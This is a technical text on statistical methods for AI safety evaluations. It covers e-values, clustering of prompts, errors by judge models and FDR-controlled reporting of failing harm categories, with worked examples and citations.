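where s is a prompt's score, s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every pair of different prompts in the same cluster, in both orders. When prompts in a cluster tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

A later paper, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), measured the size of this effect on a benchmark that turns school maths problems into templates, each with many variants. The correlation between variants of one template was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. Programming tasks from the same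 software repository were much less alike, with a median correlation of 0.034, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as precise a score as 26 tasks drawn at random.

A small correlation can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked models on about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation of the score differences within a subject was only 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap between the models. With only 14 clusters, these correlation estimates are uncertain.

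Standard remedies also need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a threshold of about 50 clusters for the usual cluster-robust standard errors. When Qiu resampled whole templates to allow for clustering, the intervals for ten templates contained the true value only 85% of the time. When the intervals were instead widened using a correlation from other questions, they contained it 93% to 98% of the time. The bet on cluster means has a guarantee for any number of clusters and doesn't require an estimate of ρ, but it is unlikely to produce strong evidence with only a few clusters.

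Not every group of similar prompts counts as a cluster. In another of Qiu's experiments, the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one draw to the next, and ordinary intervals covered the true value 58% of the time. When Qiu held the mix constant, coverage was 99%. If an evaluator would use the same mix of subjects in every repeat, differences between subjects do not add chance variation to the result.

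The design effect cannot replace the repair to the e-value, because it describes the variance of an average, not the expected value of a product. Suppose that for one template in ten, the paraphrases all pass or all fail together, and that the paraphrases of all the other templates are independent. Then ρ is 0.1 and the design effect for clusters of five is only 1.4, but the expected factor per template is 0.1 · 52 + 0.9 · 1, or about 6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula for a binomial test is only a rough approximation.

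### Repeated samples and conversations

Evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt. For a claim about a fixed list of prompts, these samples show how often each prompt produces a failure. For a claim about the wider category, the responses to one prompt form a cluster and can't be treated as independent. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sampled five responses from a small open model to each of 5,694 safety prompts. The judge marked 7.5% of the responses unsafe. If each response had failed independently at that rate, about 1,840 prompts would have produced at least one failure. Only 771 did, and those failed on average in almost three of their five responses. Even with 150 responses to each prompt, nearly three quarters of the prompts never failed.

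If the evaluator multiplies a bet for every response, the e-value is too large on average, as with paraphrases. The evaluator can fix this by betting on each prompt's mean, or on the mean of the whole template if the prompts are paraphrases too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups its data in a similar way. It treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to any of them as one cluster, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 clusters in one test.

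Sampling more responses to the same prompt soon adds little information. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 responses per prompt and found a correlation (ρ) of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. Its 2,400 responses were therefore equivalent to about 407 independent ones, or 3.4 per prompt. Under the design-effect formula, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ per prompt, here about 3.9, however many responses are collected. The study notes, however, that when all models answer the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cancel out of a comparison between models, so applying the design effect would make that comparison look less precise than it is.

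In a conversation, earlier turns influence later ones. Once a model has explained the first step of a synthesis, it may be more willing to explain the second. Ramdas and Wang require each bet to have an expected factor of at most 1 given everything observed so far. A 5% failure rate averaged over all turns doesn't guarantee this, because the rate after a first failure may be 80%. In the extreme case, 5% of conversations fail on every turn and the rest never fail. The factors from bets on each of ten turns then have an expected product of about 52,000.

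Multiplying the evidence from each turn gives a valid test of a stricter null hypothesis, that the chance of failure is at most 5% at every turn, whatever has happened before. Rejecting it shows that the chance of failure exceeds 5% at some point in some conversations, but not that the model fails on more than 5% of turns overall. To test the overall rate, the evaluator should wait until each conversation ends and bet once on the share of its turns that failed. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) follows this rule for online experiments in which each user contributes many results. The analyst may stop at any time but updates the evidence only when a user's cluster of results is complete.

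The same reasoning applies to human red-teamers. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Several conversations can also share a scenario, as in Anthropic's influence-operations test. For a claim about influence operations in general, the bet should be on each scenario's mean across its conversations.

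### Prompts chosen because earlier models failed them

Benchmark designers like difficult prompts, and one way to find them is to keep those that an earlier model failed. The e-value is then wrong for the category as a whole, even if the responses are completely independent, because this selection violates the assumption that prompts in the suite fail as often, on average, as requests in the category.

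Suppose one drug request in ten is hard, and both the old model and the new one fail on half of the hard requests and none of the others. The new model's true failure rate is then 5%. If the designer keeps only prompts that the old model failed, every prompt in the suite is hard, and the new model will fail about 25 of 50. A larger suite built the same way would make this wrong estimate look more certain. The selection overstates the new model's failure rate when the two models share weaknesses. If their failures are unrelated, it doesn't bias the estimate.

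Filtering can also hide failures. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when parts of a harmful request are in Chinese or Spanish. The study began with 300 requests and kept 190 after automatic checks on wording and meaning. All 45 copyright requests and 17 of the 20 chemical and biological ones dropped out. A language model checked whether each prompt preserved the original intent. It rejected 24 English copyright prompts that were identical to the originals and returned no verdict for many of the chemical and biological prompts. The paper reports these losses by topic, so readers can see that the results do not cover copyright.

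An evaluator with a suite of selected prompts can limit the claim to "requests that defeated the earlier model", which may be worth testing in their own right. A claim about the whole category requires a fresh random sample of requests, unless the designer kept prompts at random with known probabilities. Weighting can then correct for the selection, but only if every prompt had some chance of inclusion. Qiu makes this point about one of the programming tests, whose design excluded every task from nine of the 12 repositories, so no weighting could recover the results for those tasks.

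Even unfiltered benchmark prompts may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from a public chatbot log. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. The log contains mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

### Judges that err more in some slices

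A judge model's errors can be random, systematic or both. Asking the same judge again averages out only part of the random error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated ratings of an item by the same model had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Neither more prompts nor a correction for clusters reduces a judge's bias. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 8% of safe answers in one language, and the model under test never fails in that language. The judged failure rate is then 8%, above the tolerated 5%. An evaluator who bets on a rate of 10% will typically have an e-value of 1.3 after 50 prompts, 17 after 500 and 2.5 trillion after 5,000. The e-value is valid evidence that the judge flags more than 5% of answers, but not evidence about the model's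 own failure rate.

A judge can also miss real failures. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, compared several judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For Fanar, the ratio was about 14 to one in one setting. Another judge did the reverse. In *IndicSafe* (2026), an audit of 400 safety judgements in South Asian languages found 33 unsafe answers that the judge had passed and 15 harmless ones that it had flagged.

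Judge error rates vary between languages, which matters when languages are slices. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies. Human annotators disagreed with the judge on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted a response that began with a warning but then gave harmful content. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation may come from the annotators. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports agreement above 85% in most languages, but notably lower and more variable in Igbo.

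A disagreement rate alone is not enough for a correction, which needs two numbers for each slice: the share s of real failures that the judge flags and the share w of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from responses that humans have also graded. In terms of failures, their formula is

estimated failure rate = (judged rate − w)/(s − w).

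If the judge flags 11 of 50 answers in a category, with s = 90% and w = 8%, the estimate falls from 22% to about 17%. The confidence interval must also include the uncertainty in s and w, which doesn't shrink as the evaluator adds test prompts. In one of their examples, an interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-graded responses, even with unlimited test data.

To test whether a slice exceeds the tolerated rate, a simpler repair is to have humans read every flagged response and count only the failures they confirm. In a category with 11 flags, they would read 11 responses. Failures the judge missed make the e-value smaller, so they can hide a problem but can't cause a false alarm.

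If there are too many flags to read, the evaluator can raise the tolerated rate for judged failures. If the judge wrongly flags a fraction w of safe answers, a model that truly fails 5% of the time will have a judged failure rate of at most 0.05 + 0.95w, which is 12.6% when w is 8%. Raising the tolerated rate from 5% to 12.6% changes the p-value for 11 flags in 50 from 0.00003 to 0.044. Since w is an estimate, a cautious evaluator uses an upper bound. If the judge flags 24 of 300 answers that humans consider safe, the 95% upper bound on w is about 11%, and the tolerated rate becomes 15.5%. The 5% chance that the bound is too low can raise the FDR by as much as five percentage points, and if several languages need their own bounds, that 5% must be split among them.

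Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, correct the bets themselves with a random sample of human labels. Let e(judge) be the betting factor under the judge's label and e(human) the factor under the human's. If a human grades the response, which happens with probability π, the factor becomes

e(judge) + [e(human) − e(judge)]/π,

and otherwise it remains e(judge). On average this equals e(human), so the judge's bias cancels. To keep the factor from becoming negative, they require π to be at least 1 minus the ratio of the smallest possible factor to the largest. With factors of 0.84 and 4, humans would have to grade 79% of the responses. Grading only 20% limits λ to about 0.25, so each failure multiplies the stake by only 1.23. The method therefore suits long-running monitoring better than a category of 50 prompts.

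All these corrections depend on measuring the judge's errors on the right responses. The formula that Lee and colleagues use remains valid when the mix of responses changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this condition fails. It summarises a judge by J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. One judge grading biology answers had a J of 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for another. Using a single set of error rates for both models can reverse their order. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates the error rates separately for different groups of responses.

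How humans choose the responses to grade also matters. In the study with 5,694 prompts, one author graded 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 90 of the 200, or 45%, compared with at most 7.5% in the full test. It wrongly flagged about 17 of the 104 responses that the author considered safe, or 16%. Using that rate as w would be a mistake, because it is more than twice the share of all responses that the judge flagged in the full test.

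### What a reader needs in order to check a report

Many published results lack the information needed for these checks. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described the dependence between trials. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) covers several multilingual studies that never compared the judge with humans, or that reported only a figure pooled over all languages.

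Kaur's main example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the failure rate per response matters too, but a reader can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

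For each reported slice, the report should state whether the claim covers a fixed list of prompts or a wider population, and which unit the evaluator treated as one observation. It should give the number of prompts, clusters and responses per prompt, and the number of failures in each cluster. It should also explain how the designer chose the prompts and how many dropped out for each topic. For the judge, it should give the false positive and false negative rates in that slice, the number of human labels behind them, and how the evaluator sampled those labels.

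An entry for the hypothetical category could read: "The claim is about drug requests in general. We used 50 prompts, five paraphrases each of ten templates drawn at random from 400, and removed none. We sampled one response per prompt. The judge flagged 13 responses; two human graders read all 13 and confirmed 11. The confirmed failures by template were 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. We bet on template means with λ = 9.47, fixed in advance. The e-value was 579." A reader can recompute the e-value from the ten counts, or try a different grouping if some templates look like copies of one another.

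## Reporting only the worst slices

Once every category has a valid e-value, the evaluator still has to decide which categories to publish. Evaluators commonly apply a correction for multiple comparisons, then shorten the resulting list by dropping well-known problems or keeping only the highest failure rates. This is harmless if the correction controls the FWER, because removing entries from a list without false alarms cannot create one. If it controls only the FDR, the remaining entries may be mostly false alarms.

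### Why trimming breaks a Benjamini–Hochberg list

Suppose 19 of the suite's 200 categories fail so often that their p-values are practically zero, and the other 181 have a true failure rate of exactly 5%. For simplicity, assume the p-values of those 181 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. With α = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule reports all 19 real failures and, on average, two of the others. Here the FDR is exactly α times the share of true null hypotheses, as Wang and Ramdas note, so it is 181/200 · 10% = 9.05%.

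Now suppose the developer has known about the 19 failures since the previous release. The evaluator wants to report news, so they drop the 19 and publish the rest of the list. Everything left is a false alarm. The chance that the rule lets in no false category at all is

(1 − 0.1) · (1 − 19 · 0.1/200)^180 ≈ 0.16,

so in the other 84% of evaluations the published report consists entirely of false alarms. Its FDR is 84%, although it came from a list with an FDR of 9%. The 19 real failures caused this twice over. They loosened the cutoff for everyone else, from 0.0005 for a list of one to 0.01 for a list of 20, and they also kept the proportion of false alarms low. Dropping them removes the second effect but not the first.

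The damage is smaller with only 50 prompts per category, because failure counts are whole numbers and a false category must have at least eight failures to join a list of about 20. That still happens in about 45% of evaluations. Milder trimming also does less harm. An evaluator who drops ten of the 19 typically publishes eleven categories, about two of them false.

Trimming by observed failure rate favours small slices, whose rates vary most by chance. Suppose the 19 failing categories have 1,000 prompts each and a true failure rate of 10%, while the other 181 have 50 prompts each and a true rate of 5%. The 19 get onto the list with observed rates mostly between 8% and 12%, but a false category needs an observed rate of at least 16% to get on. If the evaluator publishes only categories with observed rates above 15%, they discard the real failures and keep the false ones. Biologists do something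 similar when they use a chart called a volcano plot to discard significant findings with small effects. Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* that this can compromise FDR control.

An evaluator who knows in advance how they will trim can correct for it. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, propose a version of the rule called Focused BH. For each cutoff t it estimates the share of false alarms as

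m · t / (number of slices that remain after trimming),

and it uses the largest cutoff, among the observed p-values, at which this estimate is at most α. In the example the 19 known failures no longer count in the denominator, so they no longer loosen the cutoff. The chance of publishing any false category falls from 84% to about 9%. The method needs independent or positively dependent p-values, and with positive dependence the trimming must also satisfy a monotonicity condition: smaller p-values and a longer initial list must never lead to a shorter published one. Dropping a fixed set of categories meets this condition. An evaluator who decides what to cut while looking at the results does not have a fixed trimming rule, so Focused BH cannot help them.

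### The e-BH procedure

To run e-BH, the evaluator fixes α and the slice family, computes an e-value for each of the m slices, and sorts them from largest to smallest. They then find the largest position c at which

e(c) ≥ m/(αc)

and report the c slices with the largest e-values. If no position qualifies, the report is empty.

For the 200 categories and α = 10%, the requirement is 2,000 divided by the number of categories reported. The last column of the table uses the bet with λ = 3.16 and assumes that the 50 prompts in a category are independent.

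| Slices in the report | E-value that each slice needs | Failures out of 50 that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 11 |
| 3 | 667 | 10 |
| 9 | 222 | 9 |
| 20 | 100 | 9 |
| 42 | 48 | 8 |

Suppose four categories have 12 failures each, six have 10, ten have 9, and the remaining 180 have at most 7. Their e-values are about 24,500, 1,080, 228 and at most 10, respectively. Position 20 qualifies because its e-value of 228 is more than 100, and no later position qualifies, so e-BH reports 20 categories.

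The evaluator doesn't have to publish all 20. Wang and Ramdas call a report R self-consistent if every slice in it has an e-value of at least

m/(α|R|),

where |R| is the number of slices in R. The e-BH list is the longest self-consistent report, but usually not the only one. Here the evaluator could publish just the four categories with 12 failures, since a report of four requires e-values of 500. They could also drop those four as old news and publish the other 16, which need e-values of 125. They could not publish only three categories with nine failures each, because a report of three requires 667.

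The proof that all these choices are safe takes only a few lines. If slice i is in a self-consistent report, then 1/|R| ≤ αEᵢ/m. The FDP adds up 1/|R| for every reported slice whose null hypothesis is true, so

FDP ≤ Σ αEᵢ/m,

where the sum runs over all slices whose null hypothesis is true, reported or not. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1. If there are m₀ of them, then

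FDR ≤ αm₀/m ≤ α.

The upper bound on the FDP does not contain R, so it holds for every self-consistent report at once, including the one with the most false alarms. The evaluator may therefore choose among these reports for any reason after seeing all the data. The proof also does not use the joint distribution of the e-values, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

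In the trimming example, the evaluator who drops the 19 known failures and wants to publish one new category now needs an e-value of 2,000 for it. An acceptable category reaches that value with probability at most 1/2,000. There are 181 of them, so the chance that at least one does is at most 9.05%.

For p-values, the natural counterpart is to require p ≤ α|R|/m for every reported slice, but *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that this condition gives no analogous guarantee. The trimming example shows why. Suppose the evaluator wants to highlight the most suspicious new category and reports it with just enough of the 19 known failures to satisfy the condition. If that category has p = 0.002, the report must contain four slices, three of them real failures, so the FDP is 25%. If its p-value is below 0.0005, the evaluator can report it alone. The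 FDR of this strategy is about 23%. Wang and Ramdas cite a bound by Weijie Su, α(1 + ln(1/α)), on the FDR of such reports under a form of positive dependence. At α = 10% the bound is 33%, and lowering it to 10% would require running the p-value procedure at a level of about 2%.

Errors in the e-values raise the bound on the FDR proportionally. If each acceptable slice has an e-value with an expected value of at most 1 + ε, then the FDR is at most α(1 + ε). If ten of the 200 categories have e-values that average 3 instead of 1, the bound rises from 10% to 11%. The bound therefore remains useful when errors are small, such as a slight bias in the estimate of a judge's false positive rate. It can become too loose to be useful if an evaluator bets separately on paraphrases that always fail together, because the expected value can then be extremely large.

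The evaluator may also narrow the search before applying e-BH. Suppose they read transcripts from all 200 categories and decide to test only 30, on weapons and drugs. Wang and Ramdas show that they can run e-BH on these 30 alone if they multiply α by 30/200, which lowers it from 10% to 1.5%. The requirement for a report of c slices is then 30/(0.015c), or 2,000/c. This is the same as before, because the evaluator chose the 30 after seeing results from all 200.

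### Closed e-BH and the choice of reports

Self-consistency is sufficient for FDR control but stricter than necessary. Xu and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition, which they call the e-Closure Principle. It is based on the FDP a report would have under every possible set of acceptable slices.

Let S be any set of slices, and suppose for the moment that S contains exactly the slices whose null hypotheses are true. A report R would then have a false discovery proportion of

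FDP_S(R) = |R ∩ S|/|R|.

The evaluator needs one e-value, e_S, for the combined hypothesis that every slice in S is acceptable. Xu and colleagues call it a local e-value. A report is valid if

e_S ≥ FDP_S(R)/α for every possible S.

One of these sets, N, is the true set of acceptable slices. Every valid report therefore satisfies FDP ≤ α · e_N, and the right-hand side has expected value at most α. As before, the bound is the same for all valid reports, so the evaluator may look at everything before picking one.

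Conversely, every method that controls the FDR at level α is a special case of the principle, with local e-values e_S = FDP_S(R)/α, where R is the method's report. These are valid e-values because, if S is the true set of acceptable slices, the expected value of e_S is the method's FDR divided by α, which is at most 1.

Closed e-BH uses the simplest choice, the average of the e-values in S, which is a valid e-value under any dependence. Take only two slices, A and B, with e-values of 15 and 5, and α = 10%. e-BH reports nothing, because a report of one slice needs 20 and a report of two needs 10 for each. Closed e-BH tests the report {A, B} as follows:

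| Slices assumed acceptable | FDP of reporting both | Local e-value needed | Average e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1/2 | 5 | 15 |
| B only | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 1 | 10 | 10 |

All three rows meet the requirement, so the evaluator may report both slices. They may also report A alone, but not B alone, which would require a local e-value of 10.

Every self-consistent report remains valid under closed e-BH, so switching loses nothing and can gain a lot. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on monthly cryptocurrency returns. For 200 coins and one trading strategy, e-BH identified 28 with positive expected returns at α = 5%, and closed e-BH identified 55. This gain matters because e-BH tends to be conservative. According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), its actual FDR is often much lower than the target.

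Under closed e-BH, evidence about one slice can determine whether another is reportable. If A has an e-value of 18 and B has 0, no report is valid, because the average over both slices is only 9. Raising B's e-value to 2 makes the report {A} valid, although B isn't in it. There may also be several longest valid reports. With e-values of 20, 5 and 5, the evaluator may publish the first slice with either of the others, but not all three. They could choose whichever of the two weaker slices involves the more serious harm.

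As an extreme case, suppose 200 slices have e-values that fall in even steps from about 20 to 0.05. e-BH reports none of the slices, while closed e-BH allows the evaluator to report all 200. The average e-value is about 10, which is strong enough evidence that not all the slices are acceptable, and similar checks on smaller sets limit how many can be acceptable. But the last slice has an e-value of 0.05, so its own data favour the null hypothesis. The evaluator could correctly state that the whole list has an FDR of at most 10%, but a reader who looked up that one slice would be badly misled. A safety report based on closed e-BH should therefore print each slice's e-value. The evaluator could also reasonably leave out slices with very little evidence, provided that the shorter report is also valid.

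Computing time is no obstacle to checking validity in a suite of 200 categories, even though they have about 1.6 · 10⁶⁰ subsets. For a given number of reported and unreported slices in S, the hardest test is always the set with the smallest e-values of each kind, so a report of 20 categories requires at most 20 · 181 = 3,620 comparisons. Xu and colleagues give a faster algorithm, which checks one report in time proportional to m log m and finds the longest valid report in time proportional to m² log m at worst. They have published implementations in R and Python.

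### Whether a better e-value method exists

Statisticians call a method admissible if no other method with the same guarantee always reports at least as much and sometimes more. e-BH is not admissible, because closed e-BH improves on it. Sun and Wang (2026) prove in *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* that closed e-BH is admissible.

Sun and Wang suppose that another procedure allows every report closed e-BH allows and, for some results, one more. The extra report must fail closed e-BH's condition for at least one set S. They then construct a joint distribution of e-values in which S is the true set of acceptable slices, every e-value in S is valid, and the other procedure's FDR exceeds α. So no such procedure can keep the FDR at or below α under every kind of dependence.

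This result concerns the whole collection of valid reports. If a method must output a single report, closed e-BH is admissible only for α below 50%, which includes any level an evaluator would want to use. The result also assumes that the method uses only the e-values and must be valid under any dependence between them. Better methods may exist when the e-values are independent. The result does not establish whether e-values or p-values are better for a given suite.

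Sun and Wang show that replacing the plain average in closed e-BH with a weighted average in each set S gives another admissible method, as long as the weights add up to 1. An evaluator can use the weights to bring in outside knowledge. For example, they could score each category by how often an earlier model failed on it, then set its weight in S to its score divided by the total score of the categories in S. Strong evidence then counts for more in categories where the earlier model failed often.

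A category with a very small weight may be impossible to report even if its e-value is large, so the evaluator could lose reports that ordinary e-BH would allow. Sun and Wang's adjusted version avoids this by first giving every category in S a weight of 1/m and then distributing the rest by score. In both versions, the evaluator must fix the scores in advance or learn them from data independent of the e-values, because scoring categories by their failure rates in the current test would use the same evidence twice.

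### How little choice Benjamini–Hochberg allows

The e-Closure Principle also covers the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, but Xu and colleagues found that the standard local e-values for the rule allow trimming only when it reports every slice in the family. In that case, any part of the list is valid. Otherwise, the evaluator may publish either the full list or nothing. If the rule reports c slices, each of them receives a value of m/(αc), every other slice receives zero, and the local e-value for a set is again the average.

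The trimming example shows why. Suppose the rule reports 21 categories, of which 19 are real failures and two are false alarms. Each of the 21 has a value of 200/(0.1 · 21), or about 95. To publish only the two false alarms, the evaluator must pass the test for the set that contains them and the 179 unreported categories. The average value in that set is 2 · 95/181, or about 1.05, but the test requires 10.

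*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) presents different local e-values that do improve the rule. The new method, closed BH, is valid under the same positive dependence as the original and never reports fewer slices. On a data set with 4,289 hypotheses and α = 10%, it raised the number of discoveries from 1,139 to 1,214. Short lists gain almost nothing. With 200 slices, a list of up to 14 grows by at most as much as it would if the evaluator replaced 200 with 199 in the original formula.

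Closed BH adds discoveries but gives the evaluator hardly any choice over which slices to report. The reports it allows all have the same length and differ only in swapping some slices for others with similar p-values. The evaluator can't return to the original Benjamini–Hochberg list after seeing the longer one. Goeman calls this amount of choice "essentially negligible".

An evaluator who has only p-values can get more choice in what to report by starting from a stricter procedure. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows any dependence, divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or about 5.9 for 200 categories. Xu and colleagues improve this procedure by the same principle, and their closed version permits reports of different lengths. On the data set with 4,289 hypotheses, the original made 225 discoveries at α = 10% and the closed version made 275. Both made far fewer than the Benjamini–Hochberg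 rule's 1,139 because they allow any dependence.

Xu and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Helmut Finner and Markus Roters showing that every subset of a list can keep the FDR guarantee at once only if the list controls the FWER. Methods such as closed e-BH let evaluators trim the list in some ways but not others. Knockoffs can offer a similar choice.

### Choosing α after seeing the results

An evaluator who fixes α in advance may later wish for a different level. With α at 10%, the evaluator may have nothing to report, when 12% would have been enough. Or the evidence may be strong enough to meet a stricter level, which would convince more readers. In the running example, a category with 12 failures has an e-value of about 24,500, so the evaluator could report it alone at any α down to 200/24,500, or about 0.8%.

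Ramdas and Wang showed that e-BH lets the evaluator choose α after seeing the results, and Xu and colleagues extend this to closed e-BH and similar methods. The exact guarantee is

𝔼[FDP/α] ≤ 1,

where α may now depend on the data in any way. The reason is that every valid report at every level satisfies FDP/α ≤ e_N, and the expected value of e_N is at most 1. If the evaluator fixes α in advance, the statement reduces to ordinary FDR control.

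Even when the guarantee holds, reports labelled "10%" can contain more than 10% false alarms on average, and the FDR over all evaluations can even exceed the average of the stated levels. Suppose slice A is a real failure and always has an e-value of 1,000, while slice B is acceptable and has an e-value of 10 with probability 10% and zero otherwise. When B's e-value is zero, the evaluator reports only A and states a level of 1%. When B's e-value is 10, the evaluator reports both slices and states a level of 10%. Both reports are self-consistent at their stated levels.

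The reports labelled 1% contain no false alarms, while half the alarms in each report labelled 10% are false. Over all evaluations, the FDR is 5%, but the average stated level is 1.9%. The expected ratio of the false alarm proportion to the stated level is 0.1 · (0.5/0.1) = 0.5, well within the guarantee. A reader who took 10% to be the FDR among reports with that label would underestimate it by a factor of five.

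The evaluator can recover an ordinary FDR guarantee by announcing an upper limit on α before seeing the results. If α never exceeds 10%, then FDP ≤ 10% · (FDP/α), so the FDR is at most 10% whatever levels they state later. A published report should give both numbers, for example "level chosen after the results: 2%; limit fixed in advance: 10%".

The e-values must not change with α. Betting with a fixed λ satisfies this condition. The all-or-nothing calibrator depends on α, so it violates the condition if the evaluator recomputes it at each new level. The evaluator may instead fix the calibrator's level beforehand and then choose a different α for the report.

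### Switching to FWER for short reports

An FDR of 10% is hard to interpret for a list of three slices, since the FDP can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For a report that short, the evaluator may prefer to control the FWER.

With closed e-BH, the evaluator can decide this after seeing the results. If they publish every slice that would be valid as a report on its own, the combined list controls the FWER at level α. A report of a single acceptable slice has an FDP of 1, so it is valid only if e_N ≥ 1/α. The combined list can therefore contain a false alarm only if e_N ≥ 1/α, which happens with probability at most α.

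A slice is valid on its own only if the average e-value is at least 1/α in every set of slices that contains it. In the running example, 180 categories have low e-values. Even if all of those were zero, an e-value of 1,810 would suffice, compared with 2,000 under e-BH. The four categories with 12 failures pass easily, but the six with 10 failures do not, because their e-values are about 1,080. The evaluator can therefore publish an inner list of four categories with an FWER of at most 10% and an outer list of 20 with an FDR of at most 10%.

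They could also publish only one of the lists, depending on its length. Xu and colleagues give the example of a minimum length r*. If closed e-BH reports at least r* slices, the evaluator publishes that report. Otherwise they publish the list with FWER control. The guarantee is then

𝔼[loss] ≤ α,

where the loss is the FDP if the report is long. If it is short, the loss is 1 when the list contains any false alarm and 0 when it doesn't. With r* = 10, the evaluator in the running example would publish the 20 categories. Had the report contained only five, they would have published only those that are valid on their own.

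This guarantee averages over long and short reports together, so more than 10% of the short reports could contain a false alarm. For example, if a model has no slices above the tolerated rate, every non-empty report is wrong, and the guarantee only limits how often such a report appears.

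## Choosing the level of detail after seeing the results

An evaluator who finds that a model handles drug requests badly can report the whole domain, a category such as forged prescriptions, or a subcategory such as forged opioid prescriptions. The narrower finding is more useful to whoever has to fix the model. But a subcategory in the hypothetical suite has only ten prompts, so some real failures will be detectable only in a larger slice. The evaluator therefore wants to look at all three levels and report each failure at the finest level the evidence supports.

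### How keeping only the most specific findings adds false alarms

Running the Benjamini–Hochberg rule on each level separately and then dropping every slice that contains a smaller reported slice does not guarantee FDR control. *Catch me if you can* (Gablenz and Sabatti, 2023) shows why with a small example. It has 16 basic hypotheses, grouped in two coarser ways, and ten findings across the three levels. Two of the ten are false, so the FDP is 2/10. Dropping the larger groups that contain smaller findings removes five true findings and no false ones, so the FDP among the most specific findings rises to 2/5.

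A real failure in a small slice often produces findings in the larger slices around it, and trimming keeps only one of them. A false alarm is more likely to stand alone, so trimming is less likely to remove it. Suppose each of the suite's three levels has a list of ten findings, nine of them real, and each real domain contains one real category, which contains one real subcategory. If none of the three false alarms contains another reported slice, the trimmed list has nine real subcategories and three false alarms, for an FDP of 25%, compared with 10% in each level's list.

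The same thing happens in real data. Gablenz and Sabatti searched for genetic variants linked to height in about 337,000 Britons, at seven levels of detail and with a target FDR of 10%. To estimate the FDP, they counted a finding as false if it contained none of the 12,111 variants identified by a study of 5.4 million people. Analysing each level separately and keeping the most specific findings gave an estimated FDP of about 20%. Their own method, described below, gave about 7.5% but found fewer of the known variants (4,121 instead of 5,203). Both FDP estimates may be too high, since the larger study could have missed some real variants.

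An evaluator who commits to one level of detail in advance has no findings to trim afterward, so the guarantee on false alarms still holds. But in simulations by Katsevich and colleagues, this approach detected very little when the chosen level matched the real effects poorly.

### The e-value linear program

Gablenz and Sabatti instead treat the choice of level as an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the evaluator reports slice i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be a weight for how valuable that finding would be. The evaluator maximises

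Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to two constraints. The first is

m − αEᵢ · Σ xₖ ≤ m(1 − xᵢ) for every slice i,

where Σ xₖ is the number of slices in the report. If xᵢ is 0, the right-hand side is m and the constraint always holds. If xᵢ is 1, the right-hand side is zero and the constraint becomes Eᵢ ≥ m/(α|R|), which is the condition for a self-consistent report. The FDR is therefore at most α under any dependence between the e-values.

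The second constraint prevents overlaps by letting the evaluator report at most one slice that contains any given subcategory. An evaluator who reports forged opioid prescriptions cannot also report forged prescriptions or the whole drugs domain.

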